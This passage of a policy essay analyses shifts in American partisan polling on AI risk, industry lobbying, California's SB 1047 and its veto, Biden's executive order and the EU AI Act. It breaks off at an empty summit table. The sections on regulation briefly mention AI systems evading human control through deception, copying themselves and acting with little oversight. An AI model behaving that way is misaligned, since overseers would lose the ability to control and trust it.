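Pew Research Center's question about AI in daily life has much larger samples and dates from before the surge. The table shows the share of each party who are more concerned than excited about it. Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Difference |
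|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats +7 |

Before ChatGPT, Republicans were clearly more worried about AI than Democrats. The surge of 2023 hardly changed the gap, because concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats.

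The parties then moved in opposite directions. Pew's national figure for concern stayed between 50 and 52 percent from 2023 to 2026, but Republican concern fell by ten points and Democratic concern rose by ten. Because such shifts can cancel out, steady national concern is weaker evidence that people weren't persuaded than it first appears.

The decline in Republican concern only partly coincides with the campaign. Pew's 2024 survey took place in August, the month after the Republicans adopted their platform. By then Republican concern was four points lower than a year before, and Democratic concern hadn't changed. If Pew's samples in those years were about as large as in 2026, a change within one party has a margin of error of a little under four points, so the Republican drop was probably real but small. Five of the remaining six points of the decline came between August 2024 and June 2025,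 a period that includes the last months of the campaign and the first months of Trump's presidency.

Concern changed most among people at the two ends of the political spectrum. From 2023 to 2026, it rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while Pew Research Center found no significant change among moderates in either party. Strong partisans tend to follow politics closely and are the most likely to know their leaders' positions, so this pattern fits cue-taking well. It could also reflect real disagreement, since a liberal who distrusted large companies had more reason to worry about AI once those companies were close to the government.

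### Whose hands AI was in

If Republican politicians had convinced their voters that AI was "woke", a tool of the left, those voters should have come to trust it less. The table shows the share of respondents who told YouGov they did not trust AI at all to do various things.

| AI task | Republicans, March 2024 | Republicans, March 2025 | Democrats, March 2024 | Democrats, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
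| Provide accurate information | 26% | 13% | 11% | 17% |
| Make unbiased decisions | 42% | 23% | 21% | 25% |
| Make ethical decisions | 45% | 36% | 30% | 34% |

In March 2024, Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to have no trust at all in AI's impartiality. A year later, after their party had won the election, the share of Republicans with no trust had fallen by nearly half. The drop was 19 points, with a margin of error of about ten, and left Republicans slightly more trusting than Democrats. Their suspicion that AI was biased against them was strongest before the campaign took up the issue.

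Republicans also became more hopeful about AI's effect on society. YouGov's *AI and Employment* (2024), a survey from the same week of March, found that 55 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats expected negative effects. In March 2025 the figures were 39 and 41 percent. The 16-point fall among Republicans is larger than its 11-point margin of error, but the 2024 sample may have been unusually pessimistic. Among all its respondents, 47 percent expected negative effects, compared with 42 percent in the other YouGov survey that week.

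A general change of mood after the election may explain these shifts better than anything in the platform about AI. People tend to feel better about the country when their own party takes power, and by March 2025 Trump had been president for six weeks. Republicans who feared AI under Biden may have worried less about it under Trump without changing their minds about whether people could control it. If so, much of the Republican change came after November 2024 and can't have contributed to a fade that commentators had noticed in May 2024. Only polls of the same people before and after the election could separate the effect of the campaign from the effect of its result.

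### When the gap opened

In March 2025, Democrats and Republicans were three points apart on extinction risk from AI, with a margin of error of nearly ten. A clear gap between left and right appeared only after that. YouGov (2025) reported the recovery that June without a breakdown by party. An October 2025 study by the research group Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about AI causing inequality and discrimination.

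Polls from early 2026 gave conflicting results on which party's voters were more afraid. In a YouGov poll, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Republicans were more worried in a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters, taken between 28 February and 2 March. In that poll, 58 percent of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52 percent of all voters. Among people who called themselves very conservative, the figure was 63 percent. The two questions were about different dangers, and losing control to a machine may worry conservatives more than extinction does. Republican voters had clearly not come to dismiss the idea of AI taking over.

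By September 2026 the gap between liberals and conservatives on YouGov's extinction question was 17 points. Since 2023 concern had risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one among conservatives, so the gap came almost entirely from rising concern among liberals. The gap can't explain why concern fell in 2024. If anything, party politics helped bring concern back, because people who opposed Trump had another reason to distrust a technology he promoted.

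Concern about jobs probably contributed too. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2026, while the Republican share barely changed, from 70 to 68 percent.

In Politico's poll that September, Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see a risk that AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen percent of each group thought it almost certainly would, but 26 percent of Harris voters saw a significant risk, compared with 17 percent of Trump voters. Including those who saw a moderate risk, the totals were 72 percent of Harris voters and 61 percent of Trump voters. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* nevertheless reported "little difference between Republicans and Democrats" in the poll, and Blaze Media also stressed how closely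 the two sides agreed.

The remaining difference between the polls comes partly from whom they compare. YouGov's figures leave out moderates, who have changed least, whereas Politico grouped people by how they voted in 2024, so both of its groups include moderates. The strength of the wording also matters, because the parties are fairly close on whether a serious danger exists but much further apart on how alarmed to be. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

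Voters for the two parties also now differ about a pause, which they did not in April 2023. In Politico's poll, 58 percent of Harris voters wanted to pause AI development. Among Trump voters, 44 percent wanted a pause, still slightly more than the 40 percent who wanted development to continue.

### Divided politicians and less divided voters

Party leaders took opposite positions on AI rules at least a year before their voters differed clearly about the danger. The campaign may therefore have affected attention through politicians and journalists without changing many voters' minds. A Republican senator who privately feared losing control of AI had less reason to hold a hearing on it once his party described AI safety rules as left-wing. A reporter might have started to cover the subject as a dispute about Biden's executive order, quoting each side and leaving out the risk of extinction.

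However, party conflict can also keep a subject in the news, because a fight gives reporters something new to write about each week. In September 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. Liberals and conservatives were further apart on AI than YouGov had found in 2023, and the subject was on front pages.

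Politicians don't divide neatly by party either. Common Dreams reported that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined the same forum in Washington that month, where speakers called for a much tougher response to AI. In an Associated Press poll from the same week, about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Yet around 60 percent of voters, regardless of party, wanted limits on new data centres.

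## Industry opposition and the defeat of California's SB 1047

The biggest political fight of 2024 over catastrophic AI risk, meaning mass-casualty or society-wide disasters, including extinction, took place in California. It did not divide neatly by party, since a Democratic legislature passed SB 1047 in August and a Democratic governor vetoed it a month later. By then technology investors had been arguing against such laws for more than a year.

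### The case against slowing down

The campaign against warnings about AI risk began partly because politicians were listening to them. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), answered the extinction statement a week after it appeared with a nearly 7,000-word essay on the firm's website. He wrote that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it", and that people own and control it like any other technology. He later said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

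Andreessen called the alarm a moral panic and divided the people behind it into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", according to SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023). The terms come from Prohibition in America, which Baptists wanted on principle and bootleggers welcomed because they sold illegal drink. His bootleggers were executives who would profit if regulation kept competitors out. He wanted start-ups and large companies to build AI as fast as they could, without rules that protected the large ones. He also wanted governments to leave open models alone. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers inside the model, so that anyone can download and change them. He warned that China would win if America slowed down.

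In October 2023 Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", as Fortune (2023) reported. This argument depends heavily on how small the danger is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying AI by a year costs a million lives that it would have saved. With 8 billion people alive, the delay is still worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

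1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125

or about one in 8,000. Someone who thinks the danger is real but small could easily accept a delay on those numbers, so Andreessen needed the claim in his June essay that AI won't destroy the world at all.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have had a powerful case if he had stopped at the benefits. Instead, he added a list of enemy ideas that put "existential risk" next to "sustainability".

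The essays, unlike the SB 1047 veto, came early enough to have contributed to the fall in concern during 2023, but there is no sign that many voters read them. Their arguments are easier to trace among investors and lawmakers, who heard them again during the fight over SB 1047.

### What the lobbying figures show

Organisations that lobby the American federal government must report every quarter what they lobby about. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, searched these reports for mentions of AI and found 158 organisations in 2022 and over 450 in 2023, according to Tech Newsday's *Lobbying hits new records amidst discussions about AI* (2024). Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gives OpenSecrets' totals as 458 for 2023 and 648 for 2024. This is an increase of 41 percent, which the article misprints as 141.

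*Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, has higher numbers because it also counts lobbying on topics such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. The spending figures in the table come from Axios (2025) and cover lobbying on every issue, not only AI.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations lobbying on AI, OpenSecrets | 158 | 458 | 648 |
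| Organisations lobbying on AI, Public Citizen | 272 | 566 | – |
| Technology companies' spending | – | $68 million | $85.6 million |
| a16z's spending | – | $950,000 | $1.7 million |
| OpenAI's spending | – | $260,000 | $1.7 million |

Corporate interests employed 85 percent of the AI lobbyists that Public Citizen counted in 2023, but most of those lobbyists had little to do with the debate over extinction risk. Technology companies employed only a fifth of the lobbyists, and many of the others worked for insurers, banks, car makers and hospitals that wanted a say in rules for their own industries. The growth in lobbying by a16z and OpenAI is more relevant, but both started from a low base, and Meta alone spent $24.2 million on lobbying in 2024.

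Lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign a success because Congress had not moved on any bill to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Congress had not regulated AI before the lobbying surge either, so its inaction is weak evidence that lobbying worked.

Lobbying has also kept growing. OpenSecrets counted 774 organisations lobbying on AI in 2025, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus*. By spring 2026, political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump were attacking safety advocates as "doomers", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Yet public concern about extinction recovered almost to its 2023 level over the same period, which suggests that industry pressure was not the main thing holding it down.

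### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the bill originated partly when someone asked the blogger's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She hadn't known that states had senators, and she worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that computing. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with a trillion parameters would exceed the computing threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tuned, or further trained, a covered model became responsible for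 the result only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
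- mass casualties, or the same amount of damage, from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

The third harm came closest to loss of control. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

The bill required developers to take several steps before training a covered model. They had to protect it against theft, make sure they could shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol with only sensitive details removed. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. Developers then had to test the model before release, and could not release it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every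 year. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill barred them from punishing employees who took warnings to the authorities, a protection close to what the right-to-warn letter had asked for that June.

The bill would have let the Attorney General sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders. A disaster alone would not have made a developer liable. A court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies.

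### Start-ups, open models and the August amendments

The $100 million threshold seemed to address the complaint that SB 1047 would crush start-ups, since very few could spend that much on one model. The more serious objection was that the bill would hurt them indirectly. Many start-ups build on open models that a large company has paid to train, and the bill made releasing such models riskier for that company.

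Under SB 1047, a company that spent $200 million on an open model would have had to test before release whether others could modify it to cause critical harm, and to withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. If a stranger could fine-tune the model to help with cyberattacks for $50,000, the company would have had to consider that risk, because the amount was far below the bill's $10 million threshold. The company would not have had to be able to shut down copies it no longer controlled. People worried about catastrophe would see the duty to test and withhold as the main point of the bill, because nobody can recall an open model, but people who depended on open models could reasonably fear that companies would stop publishing them.

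In early August, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer sent Wiener a 14-page letter opposing the bill, and other critics attacked its planned new agency, criminal penalties and "strategically ambiguous" language, according to Pirate Wires (2024). Lawmakers then amended the bill on 19 and 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The final version relied on civil penalties and replaced the new agency with a nine-member board inside an existing agency. Earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but the final version required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. The opposition therefore changed the bill substantially before it reached the governor.

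### The votes, the allies and the polls

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote fell six short, with 15 members not voting.

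The bill's supporters included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and Elon Musk. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it. So did OpenAI, as Gluck (2024) noted in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, although its chief executive had signed the extinction statement. Wiener argued that the bill only wrote into law promises that the large companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. A company might still object, because it could no longer revise or drop those promises once they became law.

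Each side could also cite a poll. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that most Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found more people against it than in favour after telling them that small start-ups could face tens of millions of dollars in fines. This described the bill poorly, since it applied only to companies spending over $100 million to train a model, or over $10 million to fine-tune one. But few respondents probably knew much about SB 1047 beforehand, so both polls mostly measured reactions to the pollster's summary.

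### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He also accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large model would face the same strict standards whether it was making critical decisions or performing basic functions.

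The first of these objections is a reason to cover more models, while the second is a reason to demand less of many large ones. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. A law based on tests of what each model can do might meet both objections, but someone would first have to decide which models to test. Computing power is a crude way to decide, but a developer can estimate it before training begins.

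It is unclear from Newsom's veto message how much industry pressure influenced him. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument, and it thanked him for the veto in a statement (CalChamber 2024). But he might have worried about the state's largest new industry even if no one had lobbied him.

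### What the defeat says about the fade

Brice's *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (2024), published in *Fortune* in December, described a16z's fight against the bill as a "winning crusade". Nirit Weiss-Blatt treated the veto as part of a broader backlash against AI panic. But the veto is fairly weak evidence that the cause had lost. Seventy-eight legislators had voted for a law about mass-casualty AI disasters, more than three times as many as voted against it, and Newsom vetoed it while agreeing with its purpose. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that relies more on disclosure.

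The fight also kept catastrophic risk in the news for weeks, more than a year after the extinction statement. Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. Its sponsors claimed in a press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that it had brought AI safety "to forefront of a national movement for action". The sponsors had reason to exaggerate the bill's effect, but Newsom had less. A state bill about hypothetical disasters probably would not have drawn in Musk, Pelosi and OpenAI if attention had simply decayed since 2023.

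It is unclear how much of this reached the public. YouGov ran none of its extinction polls during the fight, so they can't show whether concern rose briefly. Readers may also have learned more from the coverage about start-ups and open models than about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Comparing the number of SB 1047 stories that explained the dangers with the number that explained the bill's costs would show whether the fight spread the warning about AI or mostly the opponents' argument.

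### Drowned out or discredited

Two reviews of 2024 offer different explanations for the warnings' loss of influence. One, an article from the technology news site TechCrunch that OODA Loop summarised, argues that the industry's optimistic vision of AI drowned out the warnings. The article is plainly suspicious of the industry's motives, adding that this vision "also benefited their wallets". It recalls that 2023 had seemed to be the start of a "renaissance era for technology regulation".

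In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt blamed the doomers themselves, saying their scare stories lead to strict rules and then to regret. She is a committed opponent of theirs and writes a newsletter called "AI Panic". In her Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she wrote that doomers try to stop AI builders' work "by any means necessary".

SB 1047 doesn't fit her pattern very well. Newsom never signed the bill, so he couldn't regret signing it, and she names no legislator who regretted voting for it. Her claim that the liability rules united academics and start-up founders against the bill is more convincing. Some of the proposals she collected were also extreme, such as the "Narrow Path" plan for a 20-year pause, and they made it easier for opponents to present SB 1047, a narrower bill, as part of the same programme.

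Weiss-Blatt's figure of $1.6 billion for the AI existential risk movement can't be compared with annual lobbying budgets, so it doesn't show that the movement was richer than the lobbyists who opposed it. Her notes show that about $665 million came from one cryptocurrency donation, which the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. Much of the rest is grants over many years. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, told Fortune (2025) that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits, and rejected the charge of spreading doom.

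Readership figures could help distinguish between the two explanations. According to Weiss-Blatt in Freethink, a *Guardian* journalist said in mid-2023 that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best cases. If similar pairs of articles in 2024 had the same ratio, readers had not tired of the warnings, and editors who printed fewer of them must have had other reasons. A much lower ratio would suggest that readers had lost interest, but it would not show whether exaggeration was the cause.

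Researchers could test that more directly by giving 3,000 people the same short warning about extinction. A third would read nothing else, a third would also read an optimistic article by an AI company, and a third would also read a demand for a 20-year pause. If 45 percent of the first group were worried afterwards but only 35 percent of those who read the company's article were, that would support TechCrunch's explanation. The same ten-point difference among those who read about the pause would support Weiss-Blatt's. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on such a difference would be about four points. Both differences could appear, since an optimistic picture of AI may be more persuasive to people already put off by an extreme demand.

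## Did the Biden executive order and the EU AI Act make the problem look solved?

By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the American president and the European Union had both adopted rules that covered catastrophic risk from AI. These rules may have ended the alarm by making people think that the authorities were dealing with the danger. The public would then have worried less, or editors would have decided that the story was over, and both would have moved on to other subjects. The rules could have had this effect even if they didn't work, because people would have been reacting to the news of them rather than to their results.

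The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) that a public may go quiet because a policy gives it "symbols connoting the suppression of threats". In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), Downs described how problems in America suddenly become prominent and then fade from attention while still largely unresolved, but he did not give reassurance as a reason.

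### The order's reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its opening section lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security, but not extinction (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Loss of control comes up later, in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a large general-purpose model that is good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

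The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies that were developing such models, or planning to, to tell the government:

- how they were training the models and protecting the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the models' weights, and how they kept them secure;
- how the models had done in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

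Until official testing guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, or copy itself or spread.

The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that SB 1047 later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10²³. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report where it was and how powerful it was. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in

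10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

or about twelve days. Real training runs are slower because chips never work at full speed. GPT-4's training had stayed well below the main threshold, so a company could have trained another GPT-4 without reporting it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, had 270 days to write the guidance on red-team testing. Two days after Biden signed the order, his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST to do much of this work.

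The reporting rules did not require companies to get a licence or stop them from releasing a model that had done badly in its tests. Officials would have known about the danger but needed some other power to act on it.

### The Act's duties for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act went further by requiring developers to reduce the risks as well as report them. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the European market. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and low enough to cover GPT-4. The Commission can also add models that fall below it.

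The Act includes loss of control among the dangers it covers, though extinction is not its main subject either. Recital 110, which explains the purpose of the rules, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of these models to test them by current methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. They can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds that they must notify the Commission about such models.

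### Rules on paper

European negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024, and the member states approved it in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties started later, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* explains. The table shows what was still missing at moments when the problem could have seemed under control.

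| Date | Event | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order | Reporting rules (due in January 2024) and testing guidance (due in July 2024) |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | Final votes, and duties for the most capable models 20 months later |
| May 2024 | Axios writes that the doomers have lost | The testing guidance and every duty in the Act |
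| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Duties for the most capable models a year later |
| December 2024 | Concern about extinction is at its lowest in YouGov's polls | The same duties, eight months later |

While concern was falling, the Act did not yet require anyone to make an AI model safer, and the order mainly required companies to provide information. News of the rules could still have lowered concern, even though better protection can't explain the fall. Edelman, quoted in Econlib's *a must read* (2010), wrote that laws such as antitrust rules and banking controls are useful to most voters "largely as symbols". A voter who heard "Europe agrees AI rules" on the radio would not have known that the rules for the most powerful models would start in August 2025.

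### Little sign that anyone thought the matter was closed

When negotiators finished work on the EU AI Act, the European commissioner Thierry Breton tweeted "Deal!" and said the EU was the first continent to set clear rules for the use of AI, according to Techdirt. Joy Buolamwini, who had criticised the focus on extinction, called Biden's order "quite comprehensive". Neither claimed that AI was no longer dangerous. The order described its safety measures as a "foundation", which suggests that more would follow.

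The politicians at the center of the main American debates about AI law in 2024 did not argue that Biden's order had settled the matter. In December, a bipartisan House task force wrote that Congress should not burden developers "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk", according to Techdirt. Its objection was that nobody had shown the danger to be real, an argument that did not depend on the order. In California, Wiener introduced SB 1047 little more than three months after the order, and Newsom, who vetoed the bill, wrote that the state might have to act without Congress. A search of speeches and hearings might still turn up a politician who called the problem solved.

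The public also wanted more rules. In a YouGov poll from late November and early December 2024, 34 percent of Americans thought AI should be much more regulated and another 34 percent somewhat more. The total of 68 percent was almost the same as in March, which suggests that the public did not consider the matter closed.

A minority could still have been reassured, though. The 32 percent who did not ask for more regulation could easily include the 10 percent who had stopped being concerned about extinction since April 2023. Someone could also want stricter rules on deepfakes while believing that the government was taking care of the larger danger. YouGov's March and December polls both came after the order, so they would miss any earlier drop in demand for regulation. It would have been more useful to ask people in September 2023, and again in January 2024, whether the government was doing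 enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

In the same YouGov poll, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with about 34 percent of everyone else. This is further reason to doubt that official action reassured people, because those who follow AI closely were the most likely to have heard of it and so should have been among the calmest. The well-informed group was only about 130 people, but the 15-point gap is still larger than its 12-point margin of error. However, respondents rated their own knowledge, and some may have read about AI because they were already worried. The well-informed group may also have been even more worried a year earlier.

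### Why laws and fading attention arrive together

The order came too late to have started the fade. It and the European deal could have contributed to the further drop in concern by March 2024, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) examined how American government activity followed public concern. It counted 2,071 times between 1933 and 1982 that the federal government created, replaced or closed an organisation, and sorted them by policy area. Activity in an area usually peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards. This pattern would appear if government action reassured the public, but also if the government was slow to respond to concern that was going to fade anyway. The data can't separate these explanations, particularly because most of the comparisons are between whole decades.

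They also found that governments kept working on problems after the peak had passed. In five areas, including defence, welfare and education, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Officials may therefore keep working on a subject after the public stops paying attention to it, so it is a mistake to judge official activity by public attention, or the reverse.

Europe should be a better test than America of whether regulation reassured people, because the AI Act was a binding law, while the next president could cancel Biden's order. In the 27-country news count by Allaham and colleagues, existential risk made up a larger share of coverage in Europe than in North America, the opposite of what one would expect if the Act had convinced European editors that the problem was solved. But the count doesn't separate the years, so Europe's share could have started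 much higher and then fallen further.

### From the danger to the cost of the rules

The laws may have changed what people argued about without reassuring anyone. People mostly argue about whether a danger is real until there is a legal text, when they can argue about who has to comply and what it will cost, and companies have good reason to join in. Downs's account of fading attention fits this better than it fits reassurance. In an extract reprinted in the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), he described early confidence that society can solve the problem, followed by a gradual realisation that a solution would be expensive and would take benefits away from someone. Some people then become discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem because it frightens them, and others get bored.

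Nirit Weiss-Blatt's review of 2024 for Techdirt gives several examples of this change of subject in Europe. Eight months after the deal, a Bloomberg article warned that the Act could entrench Europe's lag behind American technology. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, said that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high" and that some European companies might not go ahead because they had too little legal certainty. In a September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote that regulatory barriers to growth were "particularly onerous in the tech sector", above all for young companies.

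These are good evidence that the debate about European rules had turned to costs by late 2024, but weaker evidence about the fear of AI. Mazzini complained that the Act reached too many companies, which is compatible with strict rules for the few most powerful models. Draghi was talking about regulation of the whole technology sector. When Sam Altman said that December that OpenAI had to "comply with regulation" before offering its video generator in Europe, he was probably referring partly to older laws on privacy and digital markets, as Weiss-Blatt notes. One reader of her article objected that an official's worry about growth doesn't show that the rules were unnecessary.

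The examples also came after most of the fall in concern, but Marc Andreessen and the opponents of SB 1047 had been arguing about the cost of rules for longer. The cost explanation therefore has a record of influential people making the argument, and the reassurance explanation does not. The argument's effect on ordinary readers is less clear, because a public put off by the cost of rules should have wanted fewer of them, and Americans did not.

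Counting news stories could separate the two explanations. If people thought the problem was solved, articles about AI rules should have become rarer after December 2023. If the discussion had shifted to costs, such articles should have stayed common, but fewer should have mentioned loss of control and more should have mentioned start-ups and compliance.

### Repeal in Washington and postponement in Brussels

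Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Later that month he told his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under it (Federal Register, 2025). If the order had been keeping people calm, revoking it should have worried them more.

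Concern about extinction was 36 percent in December 2024 and 37 percent in early March 2025, about six weeks after Trump repealed Biden's order. The margin of error on that difference is 5.1 points, so the true rise was probably no more than about six. If the order had caused the whole ten-point fall since 2023, and everyone it had reassured changed their mind again after the repeal, concern should have risen by ten points. The poll rules that out. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, or a larger one if only half of these people noticed the repeal, which was one of many Trump signed that day.

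Democrats had the most reason to trust Biden's order and to mind its repeal, yet their concern about extinction was slightly lower that March than a year earlier. National concern rose to 43 percent by late June. There is no obvious reason people would have waited until spring to be alarmed by a repeal in January, though a delayed reaction could have contributed to the rise.

The United States has since acted again, with Executive Order 14409, which dates from early June 2026, since its 60-day deadlines fell on 1 August. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order expands voluntary oversight of the most advanced models on national security grounds, but doesn't require licences or approval before release. Warnings about AI were front-page news again by September, so the order evidently didn't reassure the public, although even a much stronger one might not have done so after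 the attack on Hugging Face in July.

The European rules for the most capable models are still in force. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 still has the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect that day. It postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since early 2025, Americans have lost their main federal rules on catastrophic AI risk while Europeans have gained theirs. If such rules reassure people, worry should have grown more slowly in Europe than in America, but YouGov's extinction series can't be used to check this because it covers only Americans.

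## How the international summits moved from safety to opportunity

While officials in Washington and Brussels were writing rules, governments discussed AI at three international summits. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea and Britain held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. Only the first had "safety" in its name, but the official texts suggest that interest in catastrophic risk dropped suddenly between Seoul and Paris rather than declining steadily.

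### What governments signed

The British organisers gave the Bletchley meeting a narrow focus. The UK government's guidance *AI Safety Summit* (2023) named two dangers: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. Seoul's official goals were safety, innovation and inclusivity. The Paris agenda had five parts, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025): public-interest AI, jobs, culture and innovation, trust, and global governance of AI.

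| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
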